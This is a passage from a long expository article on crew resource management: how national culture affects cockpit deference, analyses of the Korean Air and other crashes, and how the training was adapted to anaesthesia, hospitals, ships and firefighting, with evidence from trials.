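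Three of his dimensions bear on cockpits:

- Power distance measures how far people accept unequal power. Where it is high, subordinates hesitate to question a superior because they don't want to show disrespect.
- Individualism measures how far people put personal goals ahead of the group's. Its opposite is collectivism.
- Uncertainty avoidance measures how strongly people want rules and clearly defined procedures.

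Hofstede calculated power distance from three survey questions:

power distance = 135 − 25a + b − c

Here a is the average answer when employees are asked how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). b is the percentage who describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and c is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them. If a is 3, b is 50 and c is 60, the country scores 50. The score rises when employees report more frequent fear, when more of them describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and when fewer would prefer to be consulted. Malaysia scores 104, the Philippines 94, South Korea 60, the United States 40 and Britain 35.

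These figures are averages of answers about office life, and critics usually object that they are a poor guide to any particular person. Suppose that people in one country are, on average, half a standard deviation more deferential than people in another, which is a medium-sized difference. If deference follows a bell curve in both countries, a randomly chosen person from the first will be more deferential than a randomly chosen person from the second only about 64 per cent of the time. An investigator who knows only a first officer's nationality therefore knows little about whether that officer will challenge a captain.

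### What pilots in different countries believe

Helmreich and his colleague Ashleigh Merritt surveyed airline pilots around the world to see whether these differences appear in the cockpit. Sharing a profession, much of their training and the same aircraft might have made pilots alike. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* reproduces an item from the original cockpit questionnaire about whether junior crew members "should not question the decisions made by" senior ones.

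Merritt then tried to reproduce Hofstede's scores with answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. The pilots' scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.96 for individualism, 0.87 for power distance and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Countries whose office workers deferred more to their managers therefore also tended to have pilots who were more accepting of rank.

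Those correlations come from the more flexible of Merritt's two analyses, which was not limited to Hofstede's exact questions. This was reasonable, because questions about office managers may not suit pilots. But it also gave Merritt more freedom to find questions that fitted the data, which is easier with only 19 countries. Merritt concluded that national culture influences behaviour in the cockpit in addition to pilots' professional culture. However, the survey measured pilots' beliefs, which they do not always act on.

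Other surveys find national differences that match Hofstede's scores less closely. *Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* compared aircrew from several countries who served together in NATO's airborne radar force. Their answers differed significantly by nationality on three of five questions, but the differences did not follow the pattern of Hofstede's national scores. *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 European countries. Staff in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance rated their organisations' safety culture lower.

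Pilots' average attitudes to rank and rules differ between countries. Hofstede's scores predict those averages fairly well across many countries, but less reliably when a few nationalities work in one organisation.

### Why American courses travelled badly

Helmreich and colleagues report that CRM courses had less effect when one US airline bought them from another, and that the results abroad were much worse. In the 1980s, many people in the industry thought that any airline could use an American course with minor changes. The early courses told first officers to be assertive. In China and many Latin American countries, where power distance is high, a first officer could hear this as advice to be rude.

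In one airline with a strong hierarchy, an instructor was delighted that the senior captains in the class agreed that juniors should speak up. The captains resumed their autocratic style as soon as they were back in the cockpit. They had agreed in class out of deference to the instructor, who was the senior person there.

Helmreich and colleagues expected other parts of the training to be easier to accept abroad. They thought collectivist cultures would welcome the emphasis on teamwork, while American pilots might hold on to the image of the lone flier. They also expected pilots in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, such as Greece and South Korea, to accept CRM more readily when it was presented as required actions. The United States scores low on uncertainty avoidance, which they suggest partly explains why American crews often fail to complete checklists.

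Automation may also pose a risk in cultures with high power distance and a liking for rules. In a survey in several countries, pilots from such cultures reported questioning automated systems less when using them, while pilots from cultures low on both traits were more willing to switch them off.

Some airlines therefore rewrote the courses. Malaysia Airlines made national culture part of its programme. Helmreich's group also hoped that error management, its proposed justification for fifth-generation CRM, would appeal to pilots of every nation. A first officer who corrects a wrong altitude as part of a routine cross-check does not have to claim equality with the captain. The two-challenge rule works similarly, because the airline has already decided when the first officer must act.

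Airlines with crews from many countries cannot design a course around a single culture. *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) describes Avion Express, which supplies aircraft and crews to other airlines and has pilots of about 50 nationalities. It runs joint exercises for pilots and cabin crew, where instructors watch whether people make decisions alone or together. Antonio De Marchi, a CRM instructor, recommends grading observable behaviour instead of teaching pilots about one another's cultures. An examiner can then judge every first officer on whether they gave the captain a clear warning in time.

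That approach may have a weakness, because the people who list the good behaviours are influenced by their own culture too. Pollitt and colleagues point out that CRM developed largely from a Western perspective, which shaped both the course content and the definition of effective CRM. An examiner who expects blunt speech might give a poor mark to a quiet but timely correction.

### Korean Air and *Outliers*

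Korean Air is the airline people most often cite as proof that culture causes crashes. On 6 August 1997, its Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway on the US island of Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. It was night, with heavy rain nearby, and the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain therefore had to descend in steps, staying above a minimum altitude at each one, but he flew below those minimums.

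The NTSB found that the captain had not adequately briefed or flown the approach and that the first officer and flight engineer had not effectively monitored and cross-checked it. It listed the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training as contributing to those failures. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by deliberately restricting a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The Board's statement of cause did not include Korean culture.

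The second accident fits the cultural explanation better. On 22 December 1999, Korean Air Cargo Flight 8509, also a 747, crashed within a minute of taking off from London Stansted in the dark, killing all four people aboard. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, was faulty and did not show the aircraft's bank. An alarm warned that the two pilots' instruments did not match, and the flight engineer called out the bank, but the captain kept rolling left until the wings were almost vertical.

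Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that the first officer either did not monitor the aircraft's attitude or did monitor it but did not warn the captain. Only the second possibility involves deference. The NTSB had described similar alternatives after the Portland accident. The flight engineer, who was also Korean, did speak up. The AAIB also criticised the maintenance work at Stansted, which had failed to fix the instrument. It recommended that Korean Air adapt imported training material to Korean culture, so it did treat culture as relevant to prevention.

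The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made Korean Air's safety record famous in *Outliers* (2008), a best-selling book about success. According to Gladwell, the airline lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures between 1988 and 1998, compared with 0.27 at United Airlines. He attributed much of the problem to "mitigated speech", the softened wording that people use to avoid offending a superior. *Culture and Plane Crashes*, by the economists Enomoto and Geisler (2017), summarises his argument that copilots in countries with high power distance show respect by hinting, and that hints do not convey how urgent a danger is.

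Gladwell interpreted the Flight 801 first officer's remark about rain in the area as a veiled warning against relying on seeing the runway. He interpreted the flight engineer's comment that the weather radar had been a great help as another such warning.

In 2013 a Korean American blogger who wrote as "The Korean" on the website *Ask a Korean!* argued that Gladwell had quoted the transcript selectively and treated ordinary remarks about the weather as coded warnings. He also pointed out that the crew already spoke a lot of English in the cockpit, which weakened Gladwell's claim that a later switch to English freed Korean pilots from their hierarchy. He used the term "culturalism" for the wider habit of explaining people's behaviour by their culture whether or not the evidence supports it.

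Two details support the critics. The flight engineer was 57 and the captain 42, so Korean respect for age would have worked partly against the captain's rank. The first officer also objected directly when he called for a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) about six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that he was right to do so and that the captain did not react properly. The captain failed to listen, but the call also came very late. It is unclear why the first officer hadn't challenged the descent earlier. He may have been deferring to the captain, or he may have been just as confused about the aircraft's position.

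Crews from countries with low power distance had made the same kind of mistake. The captains at Tenerife, Portland and Staines were Dutch, American and British, and their countries score 38, 40 and 35 for power distance. In the NTSB's 1994 study of 37 major accidents involving crew error at US airlines, the captain was at the controls in more than 80 per cent of them. One would expect this if American first officers also found it hard to correct a captain.

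Gladwell thought Korean Air could overcome the influence of culture, and its recovery was central to his argument. In 2000 the airline hired David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, to run its flight operations. Greenberg brought in outside instructors, required pilots to be proficient in English and gave merit more weight in promotion. In August 2001 the FAA downgraded its rating of South Korea's safety oversight, then restored it in December after the government strengthened its rules and its inspectorate. Korean Air had no fatal crash in the twenty years after Stansted.

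Korean attitudes to rank cannot have changed enough in two or three years to explain this improvement. Korean crews evidently can fly very safely, and the airline's organisation and the country's regulator mattered a great deal. Because the reforms overlapped, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from teaching first officers to speak up. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* distinguishes between professional, organisational and national cultures, and Greenberg could directly change only the organisational culture.

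### Three other crashes

Gladwell used the same explanation for Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian Boeing 707 that ran out of fuel near New York on 25 January 1990 after controllers had kept it circling for more than an hour. Seventy-three of the 158 people aboard died. The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for not declaring an emergency to controllers. It also cited the FAA's traffic management and the lack of standard terms for low fuel.

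The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer instead told the controller that they were running out of fuel. Gladwell interprets this as deference to brusque New York controllers. If the first officer had simply been obeying his captain, he would have used the word "emergency", so the case has more to do with language and with authority outside the aircraft than with a junior pilot's fear of his captain.

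The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) considered the role of deference to authority in the crash of Asiana Flight 214. The Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 and hit a seawall, killing three of the 307 people aboard. The NTSB's main findings concerned the crew's handling of the descent, a misunderstanding of the automatic throttle, poor monitoring of speed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777 under an instructor. The NTSB thought that his "deference to authority likely played some role" in his not breaking off the approach (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation).

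A consultant named Frey went further, telling the Foundation that Koreans defer to elders and superiors in a way that would be "unimaginable" in the United States or Canada. The NTSB's finding concerned one trainee and one instructor, and that relationship encourages deference in any country. Frey's comparison is also hard to reconcile with the American surveys in which most first officers reported hesitating to raise safety concerns.

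Air India Express Flight 812 shows how hard it can be to decide which country's power distance score applies to a pilot. The Boeing 737 crashed at Mangalore, India, on 22 May 2010, killing 158 people. The official report, quoted by Pierobon, describes a steep authority gradient between an assertive captain and a submissive first officer who wanted to avoid conflict. The first officer was Indian, and India scores 77 on power distance. The captain, who ignored the first officer's concern about the unstable approach, was a British national of Serbian origin. Serbia scores far higher than Britain, so his origin would have suggested a more authoritarian captain than his nationality would.

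Interviews and airlines' own experience suggest a smaller cultural effect than crashes do. Helicopter pilots interviewed by Kaminska, Irwin and colleagues for *Pilot Is a Pilot Is a Pilot* (2021) said that culture could affect safety behaviour and that standard procedures helped overcome its influence. Western pilots noticed a stronger hierarchy when flying with Middle Eastern colleagues, but saw the differences in teamwork, not flying skill. Nathan Johnston, who manages human-factors training at Air New Zealand, told Pierobon that few events there had a multicultural element, and that most of those also involved another factor, such as poor workload management.

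Pratama and Caponecchia (2025), in *The Influence of National Culture on Aviation Safety*, drew up nine indicators, with examples of observable behaviour, to help identify cultural factors in incidents more consistently. They interviewed 16 investigators from Indonesia and Australia and tried the indicators on 30 postgraduate students, who found them helpful for spotting cultural factors in reports. A harder test would be to remove or switch the nationalities in reports and see whether people reached the same conclusions. This could show whether investigators attribute a Korean first officer's silence to culture but an American's to a lapse in monitoring.

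The evidence that national culture changes pilots' behaviour is weaker than the evidence on their attitudes. It consists mainly of pilots' own reports and later interpretations of crashes. Observers could gather much better evidence by riding on ordinary flights in many countries, as in a line operations safety audit, and counting how often crew members challenge each other.

### Do deferential countries have more crashes?

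A 1993 Boeing study found higher accident rates in countries with high power distance and lower rates in individualist ones. In 2000, Soeters and Boer found the same pattern in losses per 10,000 flying hours among the air forces of 14 NATO countries. The pattern persisted when they allowed for the share of accidents with mechanical causes. In 2001, Jing, Lu and Peng used survey answers from different countries and found that submission to authority was the cultural variable that best explained accident rates.

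Poverty is an alternative explanation for the link between power distance and accidents. Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a review commissioned by Boeing, argued that accidents depend on a country's whole aviation system, including its regulator, airports, navigation aids, weather forecasts, maintenance and even the postal service that delivers charts. Poor countries have less to spend on these, and many of them also have high power distance.

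Enomoto and Geisler tried to separate the two. For 68 countries, they related the number of accidents from 1970 to 2012 to the number of flights, income per person, a measure of winter weather and one of Hofstede's scores at a time. Their equation for power distance, with rounded figures, is:

accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × flights − 0.0006 × income + 3.0 × weather + 0.5 × power distance

Ten more points of power distance are associated with about five more accidents over the 43 years, while higher individualism is associated with fewer accidents. Both results were statistically significant. Uncertainty avoidance and weather made no significant difference. The economists concluded that culture matters even after allowing for wealth and weather.

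But their equation is a poor model of accidents. It adds five accidents for every ten points of power distance regardless of how many flights a country's airlines made, though Malta's made 381,000 and those of the United States made 298 million. For Malaysia, which has the highest power distance, it predicts about 70 accidents, but there were 5. For Qatar, which is very rich, it predicts about minus 34.

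The data have problems too. The accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, but the flight counts cover only air carriers. The paper describes accidents as happening "in" a country but counts flights by where the airline is registered. If it sorted accidents by location, the crashes on Guam and at Stansted would not count toward South Korea's total. The eleven Arab countries in the data all have the same cultural scores because Hofstede scored them as a group.

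The controls are also weak. Income is a proxy for airports, maintenance and education, but in the countries with data, its correlation was only 0.14 with spending on airport investment and 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance. The weather measure is precipitation in freezing months, which misses tropical storms. Nothing in the equation directly measures the quality of the regulator or the age of the aircraft.

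Enomoto and Geisler published their full data, so anyone can check how closely income and power distance are correlated. The table groups their richest and poorest countries by power distance and gives each group's median accident rate.

| Income per person | Power distance | Countries | Median accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Over $30,000 | Under 50 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Over $30,000 | 50 or more | 9 | 2.8 |
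| Under $10,000 | Under 50 | 2 | 15.1 |
| Under $10,000 | 50 or more | 19 | 17.7 |

Among the rich countries, those with higher power distance had the lower median accident rate. The poor countries had much higher rates, but only two of them, Costa Rica and Jamaica, scored below 50 for power distance, too few for a useful comparison. Sorting the countries this way shows that the worldwide link between power distance and accidents depends heavily on poor countries, where culture is hardest to separate from the other things that make flying dangerous. However, this simple sorting uses the same flawed accident counts and cannot show that power distance is harmless.

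Even if countries with higher power distance had more accidents, that would not show that first officers' failure to speak up was the cause. Mechanics who will not contradict a supervisor, or inspectors who will not ground a powerful owner's aircraft, could also raise a country's accident rate.

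## How did medicine and other fields adapt the training?

Anaesthetists were the first doctors to adopt CRM. Like pilots, they spend long quiet periods watching instruments and occasionally have only minutes to deal with an emergency. *Teamwork Among All in Operating Room Seen To Be Key Human Factor* (Howard, 1993) attributes 65 to 70 per cent of incidents and accidents in anaesthesia at least partly to human error. Yet hospitals had selected and trained anaesthetists almost entirely for individual skill, much as airlines once did with pilots.

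David Gaba, Steven Howard and colleagues at Stanford University and the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, designed a course called Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management (ACRM) to fill the gap. According to *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly* (Gaba, 1995), they wrote it in 1989 and 1990 with a grant from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, and ran two trial courses in autumn 1990.

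Those first courses included lectures, a video re-enacting an aviation disaster and a video of a real anaesthetic mishap, according to Pizzi, Goldfarb and Nash in *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*. Most of the training took place in a simulator, where trainees treated a computer-controlled mannequin that breathed and had a pulse, while instructors played the surgeon and the nurse. In the later version of the course, a scenario lasted about 45 minutes, and the group then discussed the video of it for nearly as long.

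The principles Gaba lists are to lead and work as a team, share tasks, communicate, use every source of information and help, and keep reassessing the patient. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, the anaesthetist would therefore call for help early, put one colleague in charge of the drugs and another in charge of the telephone, and say aloud what seems to be wrong. After each treatment, the anaesthetist would check whether the diagnosis still fits.

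Airline crews already carried written procedures for many emergencies. The ACRM textbook gave anaesthetists similar guidance on managing 83 critical events, such as severe bleeding and seizures.

### Why "crew" became "crisis"

Howard, Gaba and colleagues (1992), in *Anesthesia crisis resource management training*, pointed out that anaesthetists had to manage life-threatening crises at a moment's notice but typically had no formal training in doing so. That is probably why "crisis" replaced "crew", which hospital staff do not usually call themselves. Both names have the initials CRM, which Marshall and Flanagan (2010), in *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, find confusing.

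Airlines want crews to build their habits on ordinary flights, but ACRM's emphasis on crises meant that it gave much less attention to teamwork in ordinary operations.

ACRM also trained anaesthetists mainly with other anaesthetists. Gaba, Howard and colleagues (2001), in *Simulation-based training in anesthesia crisis resource management (ACRM)*, describe this as training "single-discipline crews to work in teams". It is easier to organise than a course for everyone in the operating theatre, but it gives nurses and surgeons no practice in situations where a nurse has to interrupt a surgeon. A centre that opened in Toronto in March 1995 put a nurse, a surgeon and up to three anaesthetists through the same scenarios.

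The course spread quickly among teaching hospitals. A centre in Boston trained 262 doctors in its first year, and by 1995 Stanford required its trainee anaesthetists to take the course every year.

### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England for a routine operation on her sinuses and the inside of her nose. The best source for what happened is the *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (2005), which Michael Harmer, a senior anaesthetist, wrote for the clinic. Elaine's husband, Martin, an airline pilot, later added a corrected timeline based on the review and the inquest evidence. He also described the events in *HindSight* (2017), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine for air traffic controllers.

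The anaesthetist put her to sleep at 8.35 and tried to fit a laryngeal mask, a device that sits above the windpipe and carries oxygen to the lungs, but could not get it in. Within four minutes her blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 40 per cent. According to Martin Bromiley's account, anything below 90 per cent is critical.

At six minutes the anaesthetist called for help, and a second consultant anaesthetist and the ear, nose and throat surgeon joined him. They tried to pass a breathing tube into her windpipe (intubation) but could not see the larynx. By ten minutes this was a recognised emergency called "can't intubate, can't ventilate". Under published guidelines, the priority was then to get oxygen in by other means, such as cutting into the windpipe through the neck. Harmer thought this would have been "very easy", given the skills in the room.

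The three consultants kept trying to intubate for another 15 minutes. Her oxygen saturation stayed at or below 40 per cent for about 20 minutes. She never regained consciousness and died on 11 April.

The nurses and assistants had recognised the emergency. One told the doctors that a tracheostomy set, the instruments for opening the windpipe, was available, but they ignored her. Another arranged a bed in intensive care but cancelled it after the consultants looked at her, she later said, as if she were overreacting (Leslie, 2014, *How mistakes can save lives*). The inquest heard that staff "didn't know how to broach the subject" of opening the windpipe.

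The evidence for these two exchanges is weaker than a cockpit recording would be. They appear in the corrected timeline but not in Harmer's own report, which records only that staff had the equipment ready and "all seemed surprised" that nobody used it. Harmer was also unable to interview the surgeon. Nobody can now check exactly what the nurses said or how loudly they said it.

If the timeline is right, the announcement about the tracheostomy set was a hint. The doctors had to work out that the nurse thought they should use it. An assertion would have been "Her oxygen has been at 40 per cent for six minutes. She needs a surgical airway now." Even that might have failed. Martin Bromiley suspects that the doctors were under so much stress that they did not realise the nurse was there.

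Hierarchy was only part of the problem. Making the consultants more approachable would not have given the team a leader. The lead anaesthetist said he had "lost control", and the team disagreed afterwards about who had been in charge. At Portland everybody knew who commanded the aircraft, but in the operating theatre all three consultants were absorbed in the same task and nobody stood back to direct them.

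The doctors had also lost track of time, as McBroom had lost track of his fuel. Harmer recommended that in any emergency a designated person should keep records and call out how long it had lasted. This would help even a timid team, as would the fuel watch that the Portland crew lacked, because the timekeeper doesn't have to decide that a consultant is wrong. He also wanted the guidelines displayed and any staff member to feel comfortable suggesting treatment. He could not be certain that opening the patient's windpipe would have saved her, although other patients had survived similar events that way.

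### A pilot's campaign

Martin Bromiley had assumed that somebody would investigate, as happens after an air accident. The head of the intensive care unit told him that the health service investigated only if somebody complained or sued. The clinic commissioned Harmer's review at Bromiley's request, on the condition that it did not assign blame.

When he read it, Bromiley recognised fixation, hierarchy and a distorted sense of time from his own training. He telephoned doctors and researchers who had been thinking separately about the same problems, and invited them to a meeting with James Reason, the psychologist whose work informed error management. In 2007 he founded the Clinical Human Factors Group. He also told the story in *Just A Routine Operation*, a training film from the NHS Institute for Innovation and Improvement. In *The husband's story* (Bromiley, 2015), he urged hospitals to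 make changes that "avoid, trap or mitigate" errors, the three ways of managing error that pilots learn.

Bromiley did not treat the doctors as incompetent. He writes that nearly all clinicians who review the case say they would have acted differently, but most do much the same in a similar simulated emergency. He gives no figures, but his observation is a reason to doubt that knowing the guideline is enough.

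### New routines for hospitals

In a pre-operative briefing, the surgical team introduce themselves, go through the plan and say what might go wrong. An anaesthetist can use it to set a limit: "If I can't get a tube in after three attempts, we open the neck. Please count them aloud."

In a surgical time-out, the whole team stops just before the first cut to confirm the patient, the operation and the part of the body. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required time-outs since 2004, and the World Health Organization later included a similar pause in its surgical checklist. A time-out makes it easier to object because a nurse who notices the wrong leg on the form can speak up when everyone is asked, instead of having to interrupt the surgeon.

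For handovers and urgent calls, many hospitals use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It came from the US Navy's submarine service, and staff at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, adapted it in the early 2000s. A nurse telephoning a doctor at night might use it like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | "Mrs Shaw in bed four is suddenly short of breath." |
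| Background | "She had a hip replacement two days ago and was well this morning." |
| Assessment | "Her oxygen is 86 per cent and falling. I'm worried about a clot in her lung." |
| Recommendation | "I need you to see her now." |

The last two parts matter most for speaking up. Without them, the nurse might report "86 per cent" and leave the doctor to decide whether it was urgent, much as Mendenhall reported pounds of fuel and left McBroom to work out the minutes. The format also works in writing, and the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (2020) asks units to use it when they share incidents. The faculty has circulated one such incident, in which a team replacing a breathing tube could neither intubate nor oxygenate the patient.

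Hospitals also teach graded assertiveness, including the CUS phrases ("concerned", "uncomfortable", "safety issue"). *Crew resource management in the ICU* (Haerkens, Jenkins and van der Hoeven, 2012) proposes a similar series of steps for intensive care. The speaker first makes a short, blameless remark, such as "I'm not sure we did all the checks". They then use a key word with an agreed meaning, as in "I'm not *comfortable* with that decision". Finally, they ask to stop the procedure.

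A surgeon who has not taken the course may not recognize "uncomfortable" as a code word and may hear only a mild complaint. The last step in escalating a concern also differs from the one in a cockpit. A first officer can say "I have control" and fly the aircraft, but a nurse cannot take over the operation and must persuade the surgeon to stop or fetch somebody with the authority to intervene.

The US Army sponsored MedTeams, a course for emergency departments that drew on research with military helicopter crews. Pizzi and colleagues describe its central habit, the check cycle. Staff monitor one another's work, and anyone who suspects a mistake asks a question or offers information. The colleague then either corrects the mistake or explains why it wasn't one, which gives the person who spoke up a better understanding of the situation. The designers wanted staff to do this hundreds of times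 a day so that challenging a colleague would become ordinary.

### TeamSTEPPS

The US Department of Defense and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) combined many of these methods in TeamSTEPPS, which they released in 2006. It teaches communication, leadership, situation monitoring and mutual support. Its tools include SBAR, CUS, closed-loop communication, briefings, debriefings and "huddles", which are short meetings to revise the team's plan during a shift. Under its version of the two-challenge rule, a staff member whose concern gets no answer raises it again and then, if necessary, takes it to a supervisor.

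AHRQ issued a third version of TeamSTEPPS in 2023. The materials are free, and hospitals can adapt them. The government does not generally require hospitals to use the programme, whereas it does require airlines to provide CRM training. In March 2025, the US health department announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, which made it less certain which part of the government would be responsible for TeamSTEPPS.

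### How a hospital differs from a cockpit

Marshall and Flanagan warn against copying lessons from stable crews, because members of an emergency team may meet for the first time while the patient is already deteriorating. This overstates the contrast with airlines, whose pilots often meet shortly before a flight. Unfamiliar crews also don't necessarily perform worse. Pizzi and colleagues cite a simulator study of 17 military crews in which those who had flown together for less than six months made fewer minor errors than established crews and about as many major ones.

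Pilots who have just met can work together because they share procedures and phrases. Hospitals have fewer shared procedures and phrases. Howard describes an operation on a heart valve during which the patient's heart began to quiver instead of beating. A trainee surgeon put the defibrillator paddles in place and told the nurse to "shoot". Nothing happened, because staff in that room always said "hit it". The anaesthetist used the local phrase, the nurse delivered the shock, and the patient came to no apparent harm. Aviation authorities had restricted the use of the word "takeoff" after Tenerife to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

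An operating theatre also contains several professions, each with its own training and ranks. A first officer may become a captain, whereas a nurse will not normally become a surgeon. Surgeons and anaesthetists are both senior doctors, and neither is simply the other's subordinate. Pizzi and colleagues summarise a survey of 1,033 operating theatre staff, which suggests that they can view the same operating theatre very differently. Residents are doctors in specialist training.

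| | Report a high level of teamwork | Say they perform effectively at critical times even when tired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Senior surgeons | 64% | 70% |
| Surgical residents | 73% | 56% |
| Surgical nurses | 28% | 60% |
| Senior anaesthetists | 39% | 47% |
| Anaesthesia residents | 10% | 57% |
| Anaesthesia nurses | 25% | 55% |

Only 26 per cent of the airline crew members in the comparison thought they performed effectively when tired. Of these crew members, 94 per cent preferred a flat hierarchy, while 55 per cent of the senior surgeons rejected a steep one. The airline surveys spanned 15 years, when many crews were already taking CRM courses, so part of the gap may reflect training rather than a lasting difference between the professions.

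Patients vary more than aircraft of the same model, and two patients may respond very differently to the same dose. An emergency team also has to treat whoever arrives, whereas a captain can refuse to take a faulty aircraft. Checklists and fixed limits therefore cover less of a doctor's work than of a pilot's.

Regulators also have less control over doctors than over pilots. Airline pilots have to demonstrate their skills regularly in a simulator, but Pizzi and colleagues found that repeated assessment was not the norm in medicine. Haerkens and colleagues noted in 2012 that medical CRM had no international standard. Some hospitals made simulator courses compulsory for their own trainees, but sceptical consultants elsewhere could choose not to attend. Hospitals also rarely record what their teams say, so investigators have to rely on what people remember, as Harmer did.

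Finally, pilots, unlike surgeons, are usually exposed to the same danger as the people in their care. That exposure doesn't help a pilot who hasn't noticed the danger. The captain at Tenerife had every reason to want to live and still took off. The difference might make hospital staff less careful, but it may matter more to institutions. An air crash kills many people at once and in public, while patients die one at a time, often of conditions that could have killed them anyway, so hospitals have faced less pressure to change.

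### Does the comparison still hold?

Many clinicians think aviation's lessons apply to medicine. Writing as editor of a surgical journal, Rogers (2024) calls the parallels with the Portland crash "clear" in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management*. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (2025) repeats an older complaint that health care is still as fragmented and hierarchical as aviation was before CRM.

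Some of these comparisons simplify the accidents. At Tenerife, both of the KLM captain's subordinates spoke up, but *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* (2026) likens the first officer to a trainee who hesitates to challenge a senior doctor, and Haerkens and colleagues write that a steep authority gradient prevented the crew from challenging the captain.

The comparison between aviation and medicine is stronger when it concerns human limits. The Portland captain and Elaine Bromiley's doctors both became absorbed in one problem and lost track of time, although their tasks had almost nothing else in common. Some of the differences between the fields also strengthen the case for training. Marshall and Flanagan point out that people who rarely work together have to be explicit, while a well-rehearsed team can coordinate with few words. They would therefore train people to work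 in any team, roughly as airlines do, instead of drilling a fixed group. Hospitals can adopt the training more easily than the standard phrases, recordings and compulsory checks that support it in aviation.

### Ships, oil rigs and fires

By 2002 the merchant navy, nuclear power and offshore oil had adopted CRM, according to a review by Flin, O'Connor and Mearns (2002). The version used on merchant ships, called bridge resource management, kept the shared plan, the briefing and the duty to challenge. The main change concerns the harbour pilot, a local expert who comes aboard to guide the ship while its master remains in command. The pilot knows the channel but not the ship, and may never have met the crew, so they exchange plans before entering port. Without this exchange, the officers cannot tell whether an unexpected turn is planned or a mistake. International rules agreed in 2010 made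 the training compulsory for ships' officers.

The US Navy began its own research programme in 1990, two years after the warship USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. AHRQ's *Medical Teamwork and Patient Safety* describes one result, a method in which leaders guide a team in analysing and correcting its own mistakes. The Navy introduced it for several kinds of team, including submarine attack and shipboard damage control teams. Marshall and Flanagan think this kind of training works best for teams that stay together, as sailors on one ship often do, unlike hospital emergency teams.

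Offshore crews also live together, but their members may work for different companies, and warning signs can develop over hours and across a change of shift. Their training therefore has to cover handovers and how to challenge people from another company. Before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, those on board had accepted a mistaken explanation for an abnormal pressure test result. In 2014 the international oil producers' association published guidance on CRM training for teams that drill and control wells. It kept subjects such as situation awareness and decision making but applied them to drilling crews' work.

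Crisis Response Journal's *Enhancing crisis team performance* recommends CRM for firefighters. American fire chiefs had already issued a CRM manual in the early 2000s, which kept aviation's emphasis on communication, teamwork and decision making. At a fire, however, the officer in command often stands outside while the crew inside can see what is happening, so a warning may have to travel by radio. Firefighters also face the danger themselves. The pocket guide for American wildland firefighters explains how to refuse an assignment they consider unsafe. A supervisor who then offers the assignment to another crew must tell them that the first crew refused it and why.

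## Does team training in hospitals help patients?

Some hospitals have had fewer deaths and complications after training their teams, but the larger randomised trials have not shown that the training helps patients. Most of the encouraging findings come from hospitals that made several changes at once, or that researchers compared only with their own earlier results.

Researchers have a better chance of finding an effect in hospitals than in airlines, because patients die far more often than aircraft crash. Suppose that 15 in every 1,000 patients die after an operation and that training cuts this by a quarter. The formula that called for about 220 million flights in each group then gives a much smaller number of operations:

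n = 7.84 × (0.015 + 0.01125) ÷ (0.015 − 0.01125)² ≈ 14,600

This is too optimistic, because the formula treats every patient as independent. Patients in one hospital share surgeons, nurses and equipment, and researchers have to train whole departments rather than just the staff treating one patient. The number of hospitals in a study therefore matters at least as much as the number of patients.

### Fewer errors, but no safer births

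The MedTeams course for emergency departments produced a striking early result. Morey, Simon and colleagues (2002) compared nine departments in *Error reduction and performance improvement in the emergency department*. Six of them received the training, according to Brown University Health, and the others agreed to wait. Observers watched the staff before the course and again four and eight months after it. Teamwork improved significantly in the trained departments compared with the others, and the trained departments' rate of clinical errors fell from 30.9 to 4.4 per cent.

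A fall of 86 per cent is hard to accept without question. The researchers did not assign the departments at random, and Morey and Simon had helped write the course they were evaluating. Observers who know that a department has been trained may expect to see fewer mistakes there. The figure is for errors, so we cannot tell from it whether fewer patients came to harm.

Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, adapted the same course for labour wards and measured harm directly. They randomly assigned seven American hospitals to receive the training and eight to carry on as before. Instructors from the seven hospitals taught 1,307 of their colleagues, and the researchers analysed 28,536 deliveries. Their main measure was the share of deliveries with at least one of ten bad outcomes, from the death of the mother to a severe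 tear.

After the training, that share was 8.3 per cent in the trained hospitals and 7.2 per cent in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of eleven measures of how promptly staff acted, only one differed significantly. Trained hospitals began immediate caesareans an average of 21 minutes after deciding on them, compared with 33 minutes in the others. If the eleven measures were independent and the training did nothing, there would be a 43 per cent chance of at least one significant difference. But the finding is plausible, because each trained hospital had set up a team of experienced staff to respond to emergencies.

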